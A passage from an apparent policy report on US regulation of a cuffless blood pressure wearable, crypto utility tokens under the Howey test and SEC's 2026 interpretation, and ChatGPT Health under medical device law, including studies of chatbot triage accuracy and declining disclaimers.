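The feature's accuracy was central to the argument about risk, but the FDA did not discuss WHOOP's test results in either letter. WHOOP said it stood by the feature's accuracy, "which the FDA has not questioned". That is true of the warning letter, although the agency explained at length what could happen if a reading was wrong. Under the usual rules, WHOOP would have had to give the FDA evidence of accuracy before selling the feature.

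WHOOP's evidence comes from its own testing. It trained and validated the algorithm on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 users, comparing the algorithm's estimates with cuff readings taken shortly after the users woke. The sample is large, but in its launch article the company did not report the average error or say whether it had tested the algorithm on people whose data was not used for training. In answer to a question about accuracy, WHOOP acknowledged that the feature "has not been independently validated or cleared by the FDA".

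Calibration makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a woman's cuff shows a systolic pressure of 124 when she sets up the band. An algorithm that showed 124 every morning would be close on most days and could look accurate in a study of people with stable blood pressure. But it would miss a rise to 145, when she would most need an accurate reading. A convincing test would therefore have to include people whose blood pressure changed after calibration and show that the band was more accurate than repeating the cuff reading.

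WHOOP described its calibration as a one-time step. Samsung's watches must be recalibrated with an upper-arm cuff every 28 days, according to the company's *Check your blood pressure using a Galaxy smartwatch*. In Australia, a watch stops measuring blood pressure if the owner misses the deadline, which Samsung attributes to the authority that certifies the product. After a one-time calibration, people could go on trusting readings that have become inaccurate, and regular checks against a cuff limit how long that can last.

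Companies can also take cuffless monitors through the FDA's device process. In July 2025, the month of WHOOP's warning letter, Aktiia obtained clearance to sell its Hilo monitor without a prescription. Apple followed in September with a feature that notifies users about possible hypertension. At least one more company has chosen this route since the policy changed. In October 2026 the FDA cleared its ring, which tracks blood pressure continuously without a cuff or manual calibration (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring*). A company with clearance can offer its readings for medical use, which WHOOP must still avoid doing.

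## Utility tokens and securities law

A supplement maker stays outside drug law by not promising to treat disease. In 2017 many companies selling crypto tokens to the public tried to stay outside US securities law by describing the tokens as useful products, much like prepaid vouchers for a service, rather than as investments. Often the service did not exist yet, and many buyers mainly cared whether the price would rise.

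A token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and its owner can usually sell it to anyone. In an initial coin offering (ICO), a company creates new tokens and sells them to the public, typically for bitcoin or ether. A utility token is one the seller presents as a way to use a service, not as an investment. The label mattered because, unless an exemption applies, a company selling securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires disclosing a good deal about its business.

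### The Howey test

The legal definition of a security includes familiar things such as stocks, bonds and notes, as well as the "investment contract", a term Congress left undefined. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* The sellers in that case offered small plots in a citrus grove, together with service contracts that gave the sellers the exclusive right to manage the land and the buyers a share of the profits. The buyers got real land but had no wish to farm it, and the Court held that they had bought securities.

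Under the Howey test, an investment contract is a contract, transaction or scheme in which people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC (2026) issued an interpretation of how these elements apply to crypto.

The investment of money is rarely in dispute. Buyers who pay in ether or bitcoin have still given up something of value.

A common enterprise usually means that the buyers' fortunes are tied to each other's or to the seller's, for instance because the seller pools their money to build one business. The SEC had at times suggested that this element was unnecessary, but in 2026 it accepted that courts require it.

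The expectation of profit has to be reasonable, and a rise in the resale price counts as profit just as a dividend does. Whether the expectation is reasonable depends largely on what the seller told people. In a 1943 case that the SEC often cites, the Supreme Court considered what the sellers had offered, how they had marketed it and what financial rewards they had used to attract buyers.

Finally, the profits must come from other people's "essential managerial efforts", those on which the enterprise's success or failure depends. Clerical work is not enough. Someone who buys a gold coin hoping the price of gold will rise is relying on the market, not the dealer, so the coin is not an investment contract.

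Issuers of utility tokens argued mainly that buyers did not expect a profit. Their best authority was *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), in which people had to buy "stock" in a New York housing cooperative to get an apartment there. The cooperative's brochure stressed that it was a nonprofit venture. The Supreme Court held that the shares were not securities, because the securities laws do not apply when a buyer is "motivated by a desire to use or consume the item purchased". Issuers reasoned that if a token gave its holder access to a service, buying one was like buying a concert ticket.

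*Forman* was an awkward case to rely on, though, because the Court ignored the name on the instrument and looked at the economic reality. That approach helped the cooperative, whose "stock" was really a deposit on a home, but it would hurt a company whose "utility token" was really a bet on its business.

Courts had also found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky. A person can buy something useful, such as whisky, only to resell it. If the seller encourages this and promises to do the work that will raise the price, the product's usefulness does not prevent the sale from being an investment contract.

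### Munchee's restaurant token

*In the Matter of Munchee Inc* (2017) was the clearest early statement of the SEC's position, though it concerned a small offering. Munchee, a California company, had an iPhone app on which people posted photographs and reviews of restaurant meals. The app worked only in the United States. In October 2017 Munchee announced an ICO for a token called MUN.

Munchee had created 500 million MUN and wanted to sell 225 million for about $15 million in ether. It planned to spend 75% of the money on hiring developers and promoting the app, 15% on maintaining the token "ecosystem" and 10% on legal compliance. It would keep the other 275 million for purposes such as paying staff and rewarding users.

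Munchee's plan for its MUN token was plausible. The company would pay users in MUN for reviews, restaurants would spend MUN on advertising, and diners might one day pay for meals with it. Munchee planned to build all this during 2018 and 2019, but at the time of the sale nobody could buy anything with MUN.

In its white paper, the document in which an issuer describes its project, Munchee said that it had done a "Howey analysis" and that the sale of "MUN utility tokens" did not pose a significant risk under the federal securities laws. It did not include the analysis in the white paper.

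The rest of the marketing was about making money. One blog post gave seven reasons to join the sale, and the fourth was that the tokens would become more valuable as more people used the platform. The white paper said Munchee might "burn" tokens, taking them out of circulation, to raise the value of the rest. Munchee promised that MUN would trade on at least one US exchange within 30 days of the sale, long before anyone could spend it on a meal. It also promised to buy and sell tokens itself to keep the market liquid. On Facebook it advertised "199% GAINS" and linked to a video in which a man speculated that $1,000 might turn into $94,000.

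The SEC also considered where Munchee had advertised. The company promoted its MUN tokens on online forums for cryptocurrency investors, rather than in restaurant trade media or by using its own app to tell reviewers how they might benefit from the tokens. More than 300 people helped promote the sale. Some translated documents for potential buyers in countries such as South Korea and Russia, where the app was not available, so buyers could have resold the tokens but not used them in the app.

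Munchee began selling tokens on October 31, 2017. SEC staff contacted the company the next day, and it shut down the offering within hours. By then about 40 people had paid roughly $60,000. Munchee had not delivered any tokens, and it returned the money.

The purchase amounts also suggest that buyers planned to sell most of their tokens. One ether, then worth about $300, bought 4,500 MUN, so the average buyer got about 22,500 tokens for $1,500. Munchee planned to pay reviewers more if they held more MUN, but someone could reach its "Diamond Level" with 300 tokens, which cost about $20. The average buyer had about 75 times that many.

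In its order of December 11, the SEC found that Munchee had sold unregistered securities. It said that whether a sale involves a security "does not turn on labelling", and that calling something a utility token does not change the economic reality. The SEC added that MUN could still have been a security even if people had been able to use it at the time of the sale.

Munchee agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings and promised not to repeat the violation. The SEC imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's cooperation and prompt refunds.

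The finding about labels was well supported, since almost all of the marketing suggested that buyers could profit. The point about present usefulness carries less weight because MUN had no present use, so the SEC did not need to decide how it would treat a token that did, and because Munchee settled, so no judge examined the reasoning. An issuer with a working service and sober advertising might still get a different result.

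### The DAO, Telegram and Kik

The Munchee order built on a report the SEC had published in July 2017 on The DAO, an organization that existed mainly as software on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 The DAO had sold tokens worth about $150 million. Holders could vote on which projects to fund and would share in the proceeds, so they clearly hoped to profit. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities even though The DAO had no conventional management, because buyers depended on the people who had set it up and those who vetted the proposals. The SEC did not bring charges, but it used the report to warn other issuers that the Howey test applied to them. Munchee's white paper mentioned the report.

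The DAO's tokens looked a lot like shares. Telegram and Kik, which both ran popular messaging apps, could argue more plausibly that they were selling something people would use. Both fought the SEC in federal court in New York.

Telegram raised about $1.7 billion in 2018 from wealthy and institutional buyers by promising to deliver a token called the Gram once it had built a new blockchain. It argued that the private sale was exempt from registration and that the Gram would be a currency once delivered. In March 2020 Judge Kevin Castel treated the sale and the delivery as parts of a single scheme to distribute Grams to ordinary people, who would be relying on Telegram to make the network succeed. He reasoned that the first buyers had paid a discounted price and would naturally resell to the public. Telegram had told the public not to expect profits, but Castel held that this disclaimer could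 not outweigh the economic reality.

The judge issued a preliminary injunction that stopped Telegram from delivering the tokens, called Grams. In June 2020 the company agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty, and the Gram never launched under Telegram's control.

Kik raised about $100 million in 2017 through private and public sales of a token called Kin, which people would eventually spend within its app and others. Kik pointed out that it had promoted these uses. But it had also told buyers that the supply of Kin was limited, so its value would rise as demand grew. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled for the SEC in September 2020. He reasoned that the uses Kik described were not available when it distributed the tokens, and would become available only if Kik built what it had promised. Kik paid a $5 million penalty.

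Under that reasoning, the utility argument could work against the company making it. The more a token's usefulness depended on work the company had yet to do, the more its buyers were relying on the efforts of others. It was difficult for a company to raise money to build a service while claiming to sell access to one that already worked.

### Ripple and the question of who was buying

XRP, the token associated with the payments company Ripple, had been trading for years when the SEC sued the company in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, of the same New York court, reached a split decision. She assessed each way Ripple had distributed the token separately.

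Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts. Torres held that these sales were investment contracts. The institutions knew they were paying Ripple, and the company had told them how it would use its resources to increase demand for XRP.

Ripple had also sold about $758 million of XRP on exchanges, where buyers and sellers are anonymous to each other. Torres held that these sales were not investment contracts. A buyer could not tell whether the money was going to Ripple or to another holder, and Ripple had made the buyer no direct promises. Torres also ruled for Ripple on tokens it had given to employees and others, who had not paid money for them.

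The same token was thus part of a security in one sale and not in another. This follows from *Howey*, because the test applies to the scheme under which something is sold, not to the thing itself. But the result was odd policy, since securities law protected hedge funds, which can afford lawyers, but not ordinary people buying on an exchange. About two weeks later Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same court, declined to follow this reasoning in a case against Terraform Labs. He saw no reason why a company's public promises should count for less with people who had bought through an exchange.

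In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay about $125 million, compared with the nearly $2 billion the SEC had asked for, and barred the company from further unregistered sales to institutions. Both sides appealed but dropped their appeals in August 2025, so no appeals court decided which judge was right.

### The reversal of 2026

By then the SEC had new leadership. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the agency's approach to crypto as aggressive under President Biden and radically changed under President Trump. In January 2025 the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a Crypto Task Force, which later received more than 300 written submissions from companies, lawyers, investors and others. Paul Atkins, who had advised the crypto industry, then became chairman.

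On March 17, 2026, the SEC issued its interpretation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives such as futures, joined in and said it would administer its own statute consistently with it. The SEC divided crypto assets into five categories:

| Category | What it is | Examples | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | a token that people need in order to use or run a working crypto network | bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
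| Digital collectible | art, game items, or "meme coins" that people buy for fun | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool | a membership, ticket, credential or similar | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | a token designed to keep a steady value against something like the dollar | payment stablecoins | Depends on its features and issuer |
| Digital security | a conventional security that someone records on a blockchain | a tokenized share | Yes |

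The third category, digital tools, is the nearest thing to official recognition of the utility token. The SEC reasoned that people acquire digital tools to use them, as they would a museum membership, and not to profit from the work of managers. The SEC noted that digital tools often cannot be transferred. If one can be resold, its price depends on how useful it is.

A typical utility token of 2017 would not fit this category well. Munchee wanted MUN to trade on exchanges and rise in price, and MUN did not yet do anything. A token that people spend on a network is more likely to be a digital commodity, but that category requires the network to be "functional", so that people can already use the token as its designers intended. XRP met this condition, and the SEC listed it as one of sixteen examples less than three years after winning a ruling that Ripple had sold it unlawfully to institutions.

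The two positions are compatible. The SEC now says that a commodity, collectible or tool is not itself a security, but that an issuer can still sell one as part of an investment contract, which is a security. A token's usefulness therefore determines how the token is classified, but securities law still covers its sale if the issuer's promises create an investment contract.

### How a promise creates an investment contract

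According to the SEC, a token becomes subject to an investment contract when the issuer persuades people to invest in a common enterprise by promising essential managerial efforts from which they would reasonably expect to profit. Without such promises, the agency does not think people could reasonably expect a profit.

A promise counts if the issuer or one of its agents makes it. Predictions by token holders or other outsiders count only if the issuer authorized them or colluded in making them.

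The promise must also reach the buyer before or during the sale. A plan that a company announces in June does not turn the tokens it sold in May into securities. The SEC counts promises made in contracts, white papers, private messages, regulatory filings and the issuer's usual public channels, such as its website. For promises made elsewhere, it would consider how widely they circulated and how the issuer normally communicated.

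The SEC gives most weight to how detailed a promise is. A business plan with milestones, a timeline, named resources and an explanation of how holders will profit is likely to create a reasonable expectation of profit. Vague promises, or those with "no semblance of an actionable business plan", are unlikely to do so.

Munchee would probably still lose under the new approach. Its white paper had a timeline, a budget and a description of how the token would gain value, and the company highlighted its founders' experience at well-known technology firms. Munchee also linked to the video about a $94,000 return and made the 199% claim itself. But some of the evidence in the 2017 order would count for less. The SEC quoted a second YouTube reviewer, who told viewers to hold MUN until 2019, when its real value would emerge. If he had no connection with Munchee, his advice could not create an investment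 contract.

The interpretation does not adopt the *Ripple* ruling on exchange trading. A buyer on an exchange may still be buying into an investment contract if a reasonable person would expect the issuer's promises to remain connected to the token. The issuer's public statements seem to matter more here than whether the buyer knew who the seller was, which is closer to Rakoff's view than to Torres's.

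### How the investment contract ends

Earlier enforcement cases left unclear whether a token sold as an investment could ever stop being subject to securities law. The SEC now says it can, once buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer's promised efforts to remain connected to the token.

The simplest way for an investment contract to end is for the issuer to do what it promised. Suppose a company sells tokens to fund a file-storage network and promises three features by a certain date. Once it has delivered all three and announced this publicly, later buyers are not waiting for the company to finish the job. The investment contract ends, even if the company continues routine work on the network. It can also end as soon as buyers receive their tokens, if the company has already finished. If the company then makes new promises, they can create a new investment contract.

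The SEC will judge whether an issuer has completed the work it promised by the issuer's own description of that work. Many crypto projects promise to become "decentralized", meaning that no person or group controls the network, but people disagree about what this requires. If the issuer defined the term in its marketing, the SEC will use that definition. This makes completion easier to predict, but gives companies a reason to define their goals modestly.

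An investment contract can also end when a project fails. The issuer may announce, widely and unambiguously, that it is abandoning the project, or so much time may pass without any sign of work that buyers stop expecting it. In both cases, securities law stops applying to the token because buyers no longer have any managerial effort to rely on.

Breaking its promise does not free a company from liability for the original sale. If it should have registered the offering and didn't, its investors keep their legal rights against it. They can also sue over false statements, including any about what the company would build. The broken promise mainly affects later trading, because people can then buy and sell the abandoned token without treating each trade as a securities transaction.

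### Whether the SEC confused the token with the sale

For years the crypto industry's main legal complaint was that the SEC treated tokens themselves as securities when, at most, some sales of them were. The 2017 order gives the complaint some support. It says repeatedly that MUN tokens "were securities" and at one point that they "are" investment contracts. In *Howey*, by comparison, nobody thought the orange trees were securities. Castel had made the same distinction in the Telegram case, where he found that the security was the whole arrangement, not the Gram alone.

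The distinction between a token and the investment contract under which it was sold matters a great deal for exchanges, though it made no difference to Munchee, which was selling its own tokens with its own promises. If a token is permanently a security, anyone who runs a market in it may need to register as a securities exchange, however long ago the issuer finished its work. If the security is the original deal between issuer and buyer, later trades may fall outside the law. The SEC has now largely accepted the second view. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) calls the separation of the asset from the investment contract a "critical distinction" and says the agency included it in the rules it proposed that August.

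Critics, including Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, also objected that the SEC was making policy through lawsuits instead of writing rules that crypto companies could follow. Issuers could reasonably say that the law was unclear for tokens with a working use, since two judges in the same courthouse disagreed about exchange sales. That argument is less persuasive as a defense of companies like Munchee, because Munchee had read the SEC's report on The DAO by October 2017.

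There was also a case for a loose test. The Supreme Court has said the definition is flexible so that promoters cannot escape it by inventing new instruments, and promoters could have used a precise rule to work out what to avoid.

### Careful silence

The new interpretation is open to the opposite criticism, that it shows issuers how to avoid securities law by saying less. The SEC encourages issuers to describe their plans clearly, with timelines and milestones. But it also says that detailed plans are likely to create an investment contract, which brings the duties of securities law, and that vague plans are unlikely to do so.

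Two companies might have the same half-built network and the same token. If the first publishes a roadmap, names its engineers and says when the work will be finished, it has to register or find an exemption. The second says only that its token "will power the future of storage" and lets its fans speculate about the price. It doesn't have to do either, even though its buyers know less and probably face more risk.

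In the SEC's defense, *Howey* requires a reasonable expectation of profit from others' efforts, and a buyer who has been told almost nothing has little basis for one. Securities law was not meant to cover every speculative purchase. The second company might also raise less money by staying silent, because investors should pay less for a token with no plan behind it.

The market for meme coins is a reason to doubt that last point. These tokens usually have little or no function, and their creators typically promise nothing. The SEC says a creator seeks to attract an online community to buy and trade the coin, and many people do. It treats meme coins as collectibles bought for entertainment and social reasons. That is no doubt true of some buyers, but others hope to sell at a higher price. Because nobody has promised these buyers anything, their purchases are not investment contracts under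 the SEC's interpretation.

A silent issuer still takes some risk. The interpretation does not replace the Howey test, which binds the SEC, and a court could find in the whole scheme an implied promise that the agency would overlook. If a company has raised millions of dollars for an unfinished network and kept a large share of the tokens, a judge may well think that buyers reasonably expected the company to finish the network. In *Howey*, the Court considered the structure of the deal as well as the sales talk. The SEC also said it may refine or revise its views after public comment.

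It is hard to predict how often issuers will choose silence. They would have less incentive to do so if keeping detailed promises became less burdensome, which the SEC tried to achieve in its next proposal.

### Regulation Crypto Assets and the Clarity Act

On August 18, 2026, the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, its first set of rules designed specifically for crypto offerings. The rules would cover investment contracts whose only subject is a token that is not itself a security. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) gives the example of an issuer that sells such a token while promising to develop certain features, providing a business plan and explaining how holders will profit.

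Under current law, that issuer must register or fit within an exemption written for other kinds of business. The proposal would add two exemptions. A startup could raise up to $5 million over four years, and a larger "fundraising exemption" would allow up to $75 million in any 12 months. Munchee's $15 million target would have exceeded the first limit but not the second. In its press release, the SEC (2026) presented the proposal and the March interpretation as parts of a single regime that would remove long-standing barriers to raising money.

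The rules would also let an issuer file Form TR to certify that it had completed its promised managerial efforts or permanently stopped them, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026). The token would then qualify for a safe harbor from the definition of an investment contract. This would turn the March interpretation's fairly loose test, based on what buyers can still reasonably expect, into a dated public filing. The proposal would also override state registration requirements for these offerings and for some later trading.

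The exemptions would reduce the problem of silence but not remove it. A company could publish a detailed roadmap without full registration, but a company that promises nothing would still need no exemption.

Public comments were due by October 20, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted a final version. The proposal is also fairly narrow. WilmerHale notes that it does not cover tokens that are themselves securities or the registration of exchanges and other intermediaries.

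Congress had been working on a much broader bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, usually called the Clarity Act, and the House passed a version in 2025. The bill runs to more than 600 pages and would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with most of the responsibility going to the CFTC, a far smaller agency. Critics told NPR that the industry wanted this arrangement to avoid strict supervision, which industry executives denied. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of the crypto exchange Coinbase, argued that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight and that even people who hated crypto should want it regulated.

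The Clarity Act failed to advance in the Senate on September 15, 2026. It needed 60 votes and got 49, with 50 against. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Its backers could try again, but there has been no sign of progress since the vote.

The failure leaves token issuers depending on an interpretation that the SEC adopted without new legislation and could withdraw the same way. A buyer may still sue a company that relied on the March document to sell tokens, and so may the SEC in a few years if its view changes. The court would then apply the 1946 test.

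## ChatGPT Health and medical questions put to general chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after the FDA relaxed its policy on wearables. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The new product put those conversations in their own section of the app and let users add their medical records.

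### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

American users can connect lab results, visit summaries and clinical history through the company b.well. They can also connect Apple Health, which holds data on sleep and activity, and apps such as MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT uses this information to answer questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?", one of OpenAI's samples.

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health can help people understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan their diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. It also says that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it. Supplement makers must print a disclaimer that Congress wrote, but OpenAI chose its own wording. That wording does not mention preventing disease, which is also a medical purpose under the device definition.

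OpenAI was less restrained in describing what the chatbot could do. Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, told reporters that the chatbot could put every question "in the context of your entire medical history", according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*. OpenAI had worked with more than 260 physicians, who gave feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times. Their advice shaped how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician.

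OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users and left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where Axios said local regulations required more compliance work.

Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare four days later. Much of it is for organizations and connects to billing codes, Medicare coverage rules and the medical literature, but individual subscribers can let Claude read their lab results, health records and data from wearables. The law firm Epstein Becker Green found OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms similar. Both companies disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment, and Anthropic directs users to health professionals for personalized guidance.

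A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice over a careless mistake, but if someone relies on a chatbot's wrong answer, their legal rights depend mainly on a contract that the company wrote. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not usually cover these consumer products, though consumer protection law and some state privacy laws may.

Both companies use informational framing, presenting their AI products as sources of information and not as diagnosis, treatment or professional advice. Websites such as WebMD have long offered medical information, but they show every reader the same article. These chatbots answer a person's questions using their own medical records, which makes them more like 23andMe's reports.

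### How device law applies to a chatbot for patients

The FDA can assess each function of ChatGPT Health separately, so it would not have to decide whether the whole product is a medical device. Some functions are easy to classify. Comparing insurance plans does not involve diagnosis. Suggesting a workout falls under the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, or under the FDA's wellness policy if the seller mentions a disease in a way the policy permits.

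Software that explains test results is harder to classify. Congress excluded software that stores or displays lab results from the definition of a medical device, but not software that its seller intends to interpret them. Software outside the exclusion is a device only if its seller also intends a medical purpose. Suppose a woman uploads a blood test and asks what ferritin is. The chatbot explains, as an encyclopedia would, that it reflects how much iron the body has stored. She then mentions that she is always tired and has heavy periods, and the chatbot replies that she probably has iron-deficiency anemia. The second answer looks like a diagnosis, although OpenAI did not change the product between the two answers.

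Companies that sell to doctors have another way out. The 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded healthy-lifestyle software in 2016, also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. The software must meet four conditions, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
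- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- Its seller intends it to support a health care professional or give that professional recommendations.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition explains why the exemption covers only software for professionals. A doctor can compare a recommendation with the guidelines and examine the patient. Most patients can do neither, so showing them the reasoning would not protect them much. If a company sold the same program to doctors and to the public, only the doctors' version would qualify for the exemption. The public version would be a device only if it met the definition of one.

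### The January 2026 guidance and Makary's remarks

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support on January 6, 2026, the same day as its wellness policy. The main change concerned software that gives a doctor one answer. In 2022 the agency had said such software failed the third condition and that a list of options was safer. In 2026 it said it would ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

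The revision is hard to follow because the FDA kept its statement that a specific diagnostic or treatment "output or directive" fails the condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) called the changes on this point significant but "a bit confusing". Covington (2026) judged that the guidance clarified several issues but was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The more lenient treatment applied to software for professionals, so it did not directly help ChatGPT Health.

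Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, described a much broader policy. He told Fox Business that if a tool was "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", the agency was "not going to outrun that lion". MeriTalk reported that he said the FDA would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result, but would guard against "major safety concerns". He also said "let's let the market decide" about products whose sellers do not claim they are medical grade, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*.

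In March he told Healthcare Brew (2026) that society had decided to accept the risks of people occasionally getting medical information from a Google search or ChatGPT. He thought the FDA's existing approach to AI was stifling innovation.

His predecessor, Robert Califf, had taken a different view. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*, Califf said large language models had "got to be regulated" and that the leading companies wanted regulation, but that even they had few good suggestions for how to do it.

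Makary had a practical point, since the FDA could not check every answer from a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, and a strict rule might remove something valuable. Even the technologist Anil Dash, who thought the launch was a bad idea, told his followers that chatbots were far more accessible than the care most people could afford, and often roughly accurate. But the comparison with Google was weaker for a product that reads a person's medical records.

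Companies would also be unwise to rely on what Makary said in an interview. He did not say how the device definition applied to chatbots, and the guidance published that day did not exempt tools for patients. By August, Kyle Diamantas was the FDA's acting commissioner. 23andMe had also reported encouragement from a commissioner, but the FDA still objected to its tests.

### The argument that health chatbots are already devices

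Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argued in the center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (May 2026) that the FDA already has the authority it needs. They pointed out that OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle ChatGPT Health's intended use, because the FDA can also consider the product's design and how customers use it. Some people will ask ChatGPT Health about a persistent cough or a suspicious mark on their skin to avoid the cost of a doctor. Martin and Peile reasoned that if OpenAI has not built in safeguards to prevent this, it has chosen a design that allows diagnosis, so diagnosis is part of the product's intended use.

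The FDA could discount OpenAI's disclaimer, as it did WHOOP's. The argument about known use is sound but limited. The protection the FDA added in 2021 for firms that merely know of unapproved uses would not cover OpenAI, because people asking about their own symptoms are not health care providers. OpenAI's knowledge would therefore count as evidence, but it might not be enough. The 230 million weekly users include people asking about recipes and running shoes, and OpenAI did not say how many wanted a diagnosis.

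The weakest part of Martin and Peile's case is the argument about missing safeguards. A company that makes kitchen scales does not intend people to weigh illegal drugs just because the scales let them. The FDA's example of software with a locked medical function gives Martin and Peile some support, but the company in that example had built the function for a medical purpose, whereas a chatbot answers medical questions with the same general abilities it uses to answer questions about car repair.

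Martin and Peile could have made more use of what OpenAI built. It connected the chatbot to clinical records, had doctors assess its answers, and tested how well it recognized when someone needed care. These design decisions made the product better at medical questions. OpenAI could answer that each of them also serves someone who only wants to understand a blood test before an appointment. It could add that treating doctors' feedback as proof of medical intent would punish companies for making their products safer. That would be a bad incentive, but the regulation doesn't exclude evidence for that reason.

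The case is therefore stronger against the Health section than against ordinary ChatGPT. A court would struggle to find one purpose in a product that people also use to write code and plan holidays. By giving health its own space, OpenAI offered users better privacy, but it also gave the FDA a product with a single subject and a list of stated uses. The FDA's best target would probably be the interpretation of a user's own results. Martin and Peile say the agency should be "obligated" to act, but it would usually have discretion over enforcement.

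### What the studies found

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman and colleagues gave two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a medical device, then asked them for help with clinical scenarios. Both models still readily produced device-like output, including specific diagnoses and treatments in emergencies. This shows what the models could do, but intended use also depends on what a company says, designs and knows. The finding matters most for companies that hope to keep a chatbot outside device law by instructing it to follow the FDA's criteria. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones follow instructions much better.

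In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three models or whatever method they would normally use at home. Each person read about a medical situation and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those using their usual methods, and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time.

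The participants often left out important details that a doctor would have known to ask about, and they did not always pick the correct suggestion from the ones the chatbot offered. The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, and a current chatbot may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people might describe their own pain more carefully. Still, the trial shows why a regulator can't rely on high scores on medical questions to judge how safe a product is when the public uses it.

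Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first major test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 medical cases and presented each under 16 different conditions, for example with a friend playing down the symptoms. The chatbot recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that the chatbot's responses to suicidal thoughts were also unreliable.

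That result is worrying because OpenAI had emphasized appropriate escalation. The 52% figure is less precise than it looks, because only some of the 60 cases were emergencies, and a few difficult ones, each repeated 16 times, could change it substantially. The researchers also supplied complete written cases, whereas in a real conversation the chatbot might ask a question that revealed the danger, or the user might forget to mention the crucial symptom. OpenAI can update the model at any time, so the result describes the product as it was in early 2026.

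Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in a broader test were "highly problematic". AI diagnosis has improved quickly, however. By August 2026, The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) described AI as excelling at diagnosis, while doctors remained better at weighing treatment options.

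Someone with an unexplained illness and no doctor could benefit greatly from a good diagnosis. None of these studies measured that benefit or counted the people a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time. They also did not compare chatbots with no care at all, which is the real alternative for some users. The evidence supports concern about emergencies more than a general conclusion that chatbots leave people worse off.

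### Disclaimers in the answers

Users may never read OpenAI's launch page or terms, so a warning in the answer itself would be more likely to reach them. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou counted such warnings in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025). They put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, and asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images. The share of answers to questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to less than 1% in 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

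Users may not have lost much when chatbots dropped their disclaimers. Research on supplements suggests that a standard disclaimer has little effect on what people believe, and people learn to skip a warning that a chatbot repeats in every answer. Advice to go to hospital tonight is more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. Some disclaimers may have disappeared because companies grew more confident in their models.

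The decline in disclaimers weakens the companies' legal position. No federal rule like the one for supplement labels requires AI companies to put a disclaimer in an answer, so a company can deny any medical purpose in its terms while its chatbot interprets a mammogram without any caveat. If the FDA argued that this denial did not reflect how the product worked, such answers would be useful evidence.

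### The FDA's discussion paper

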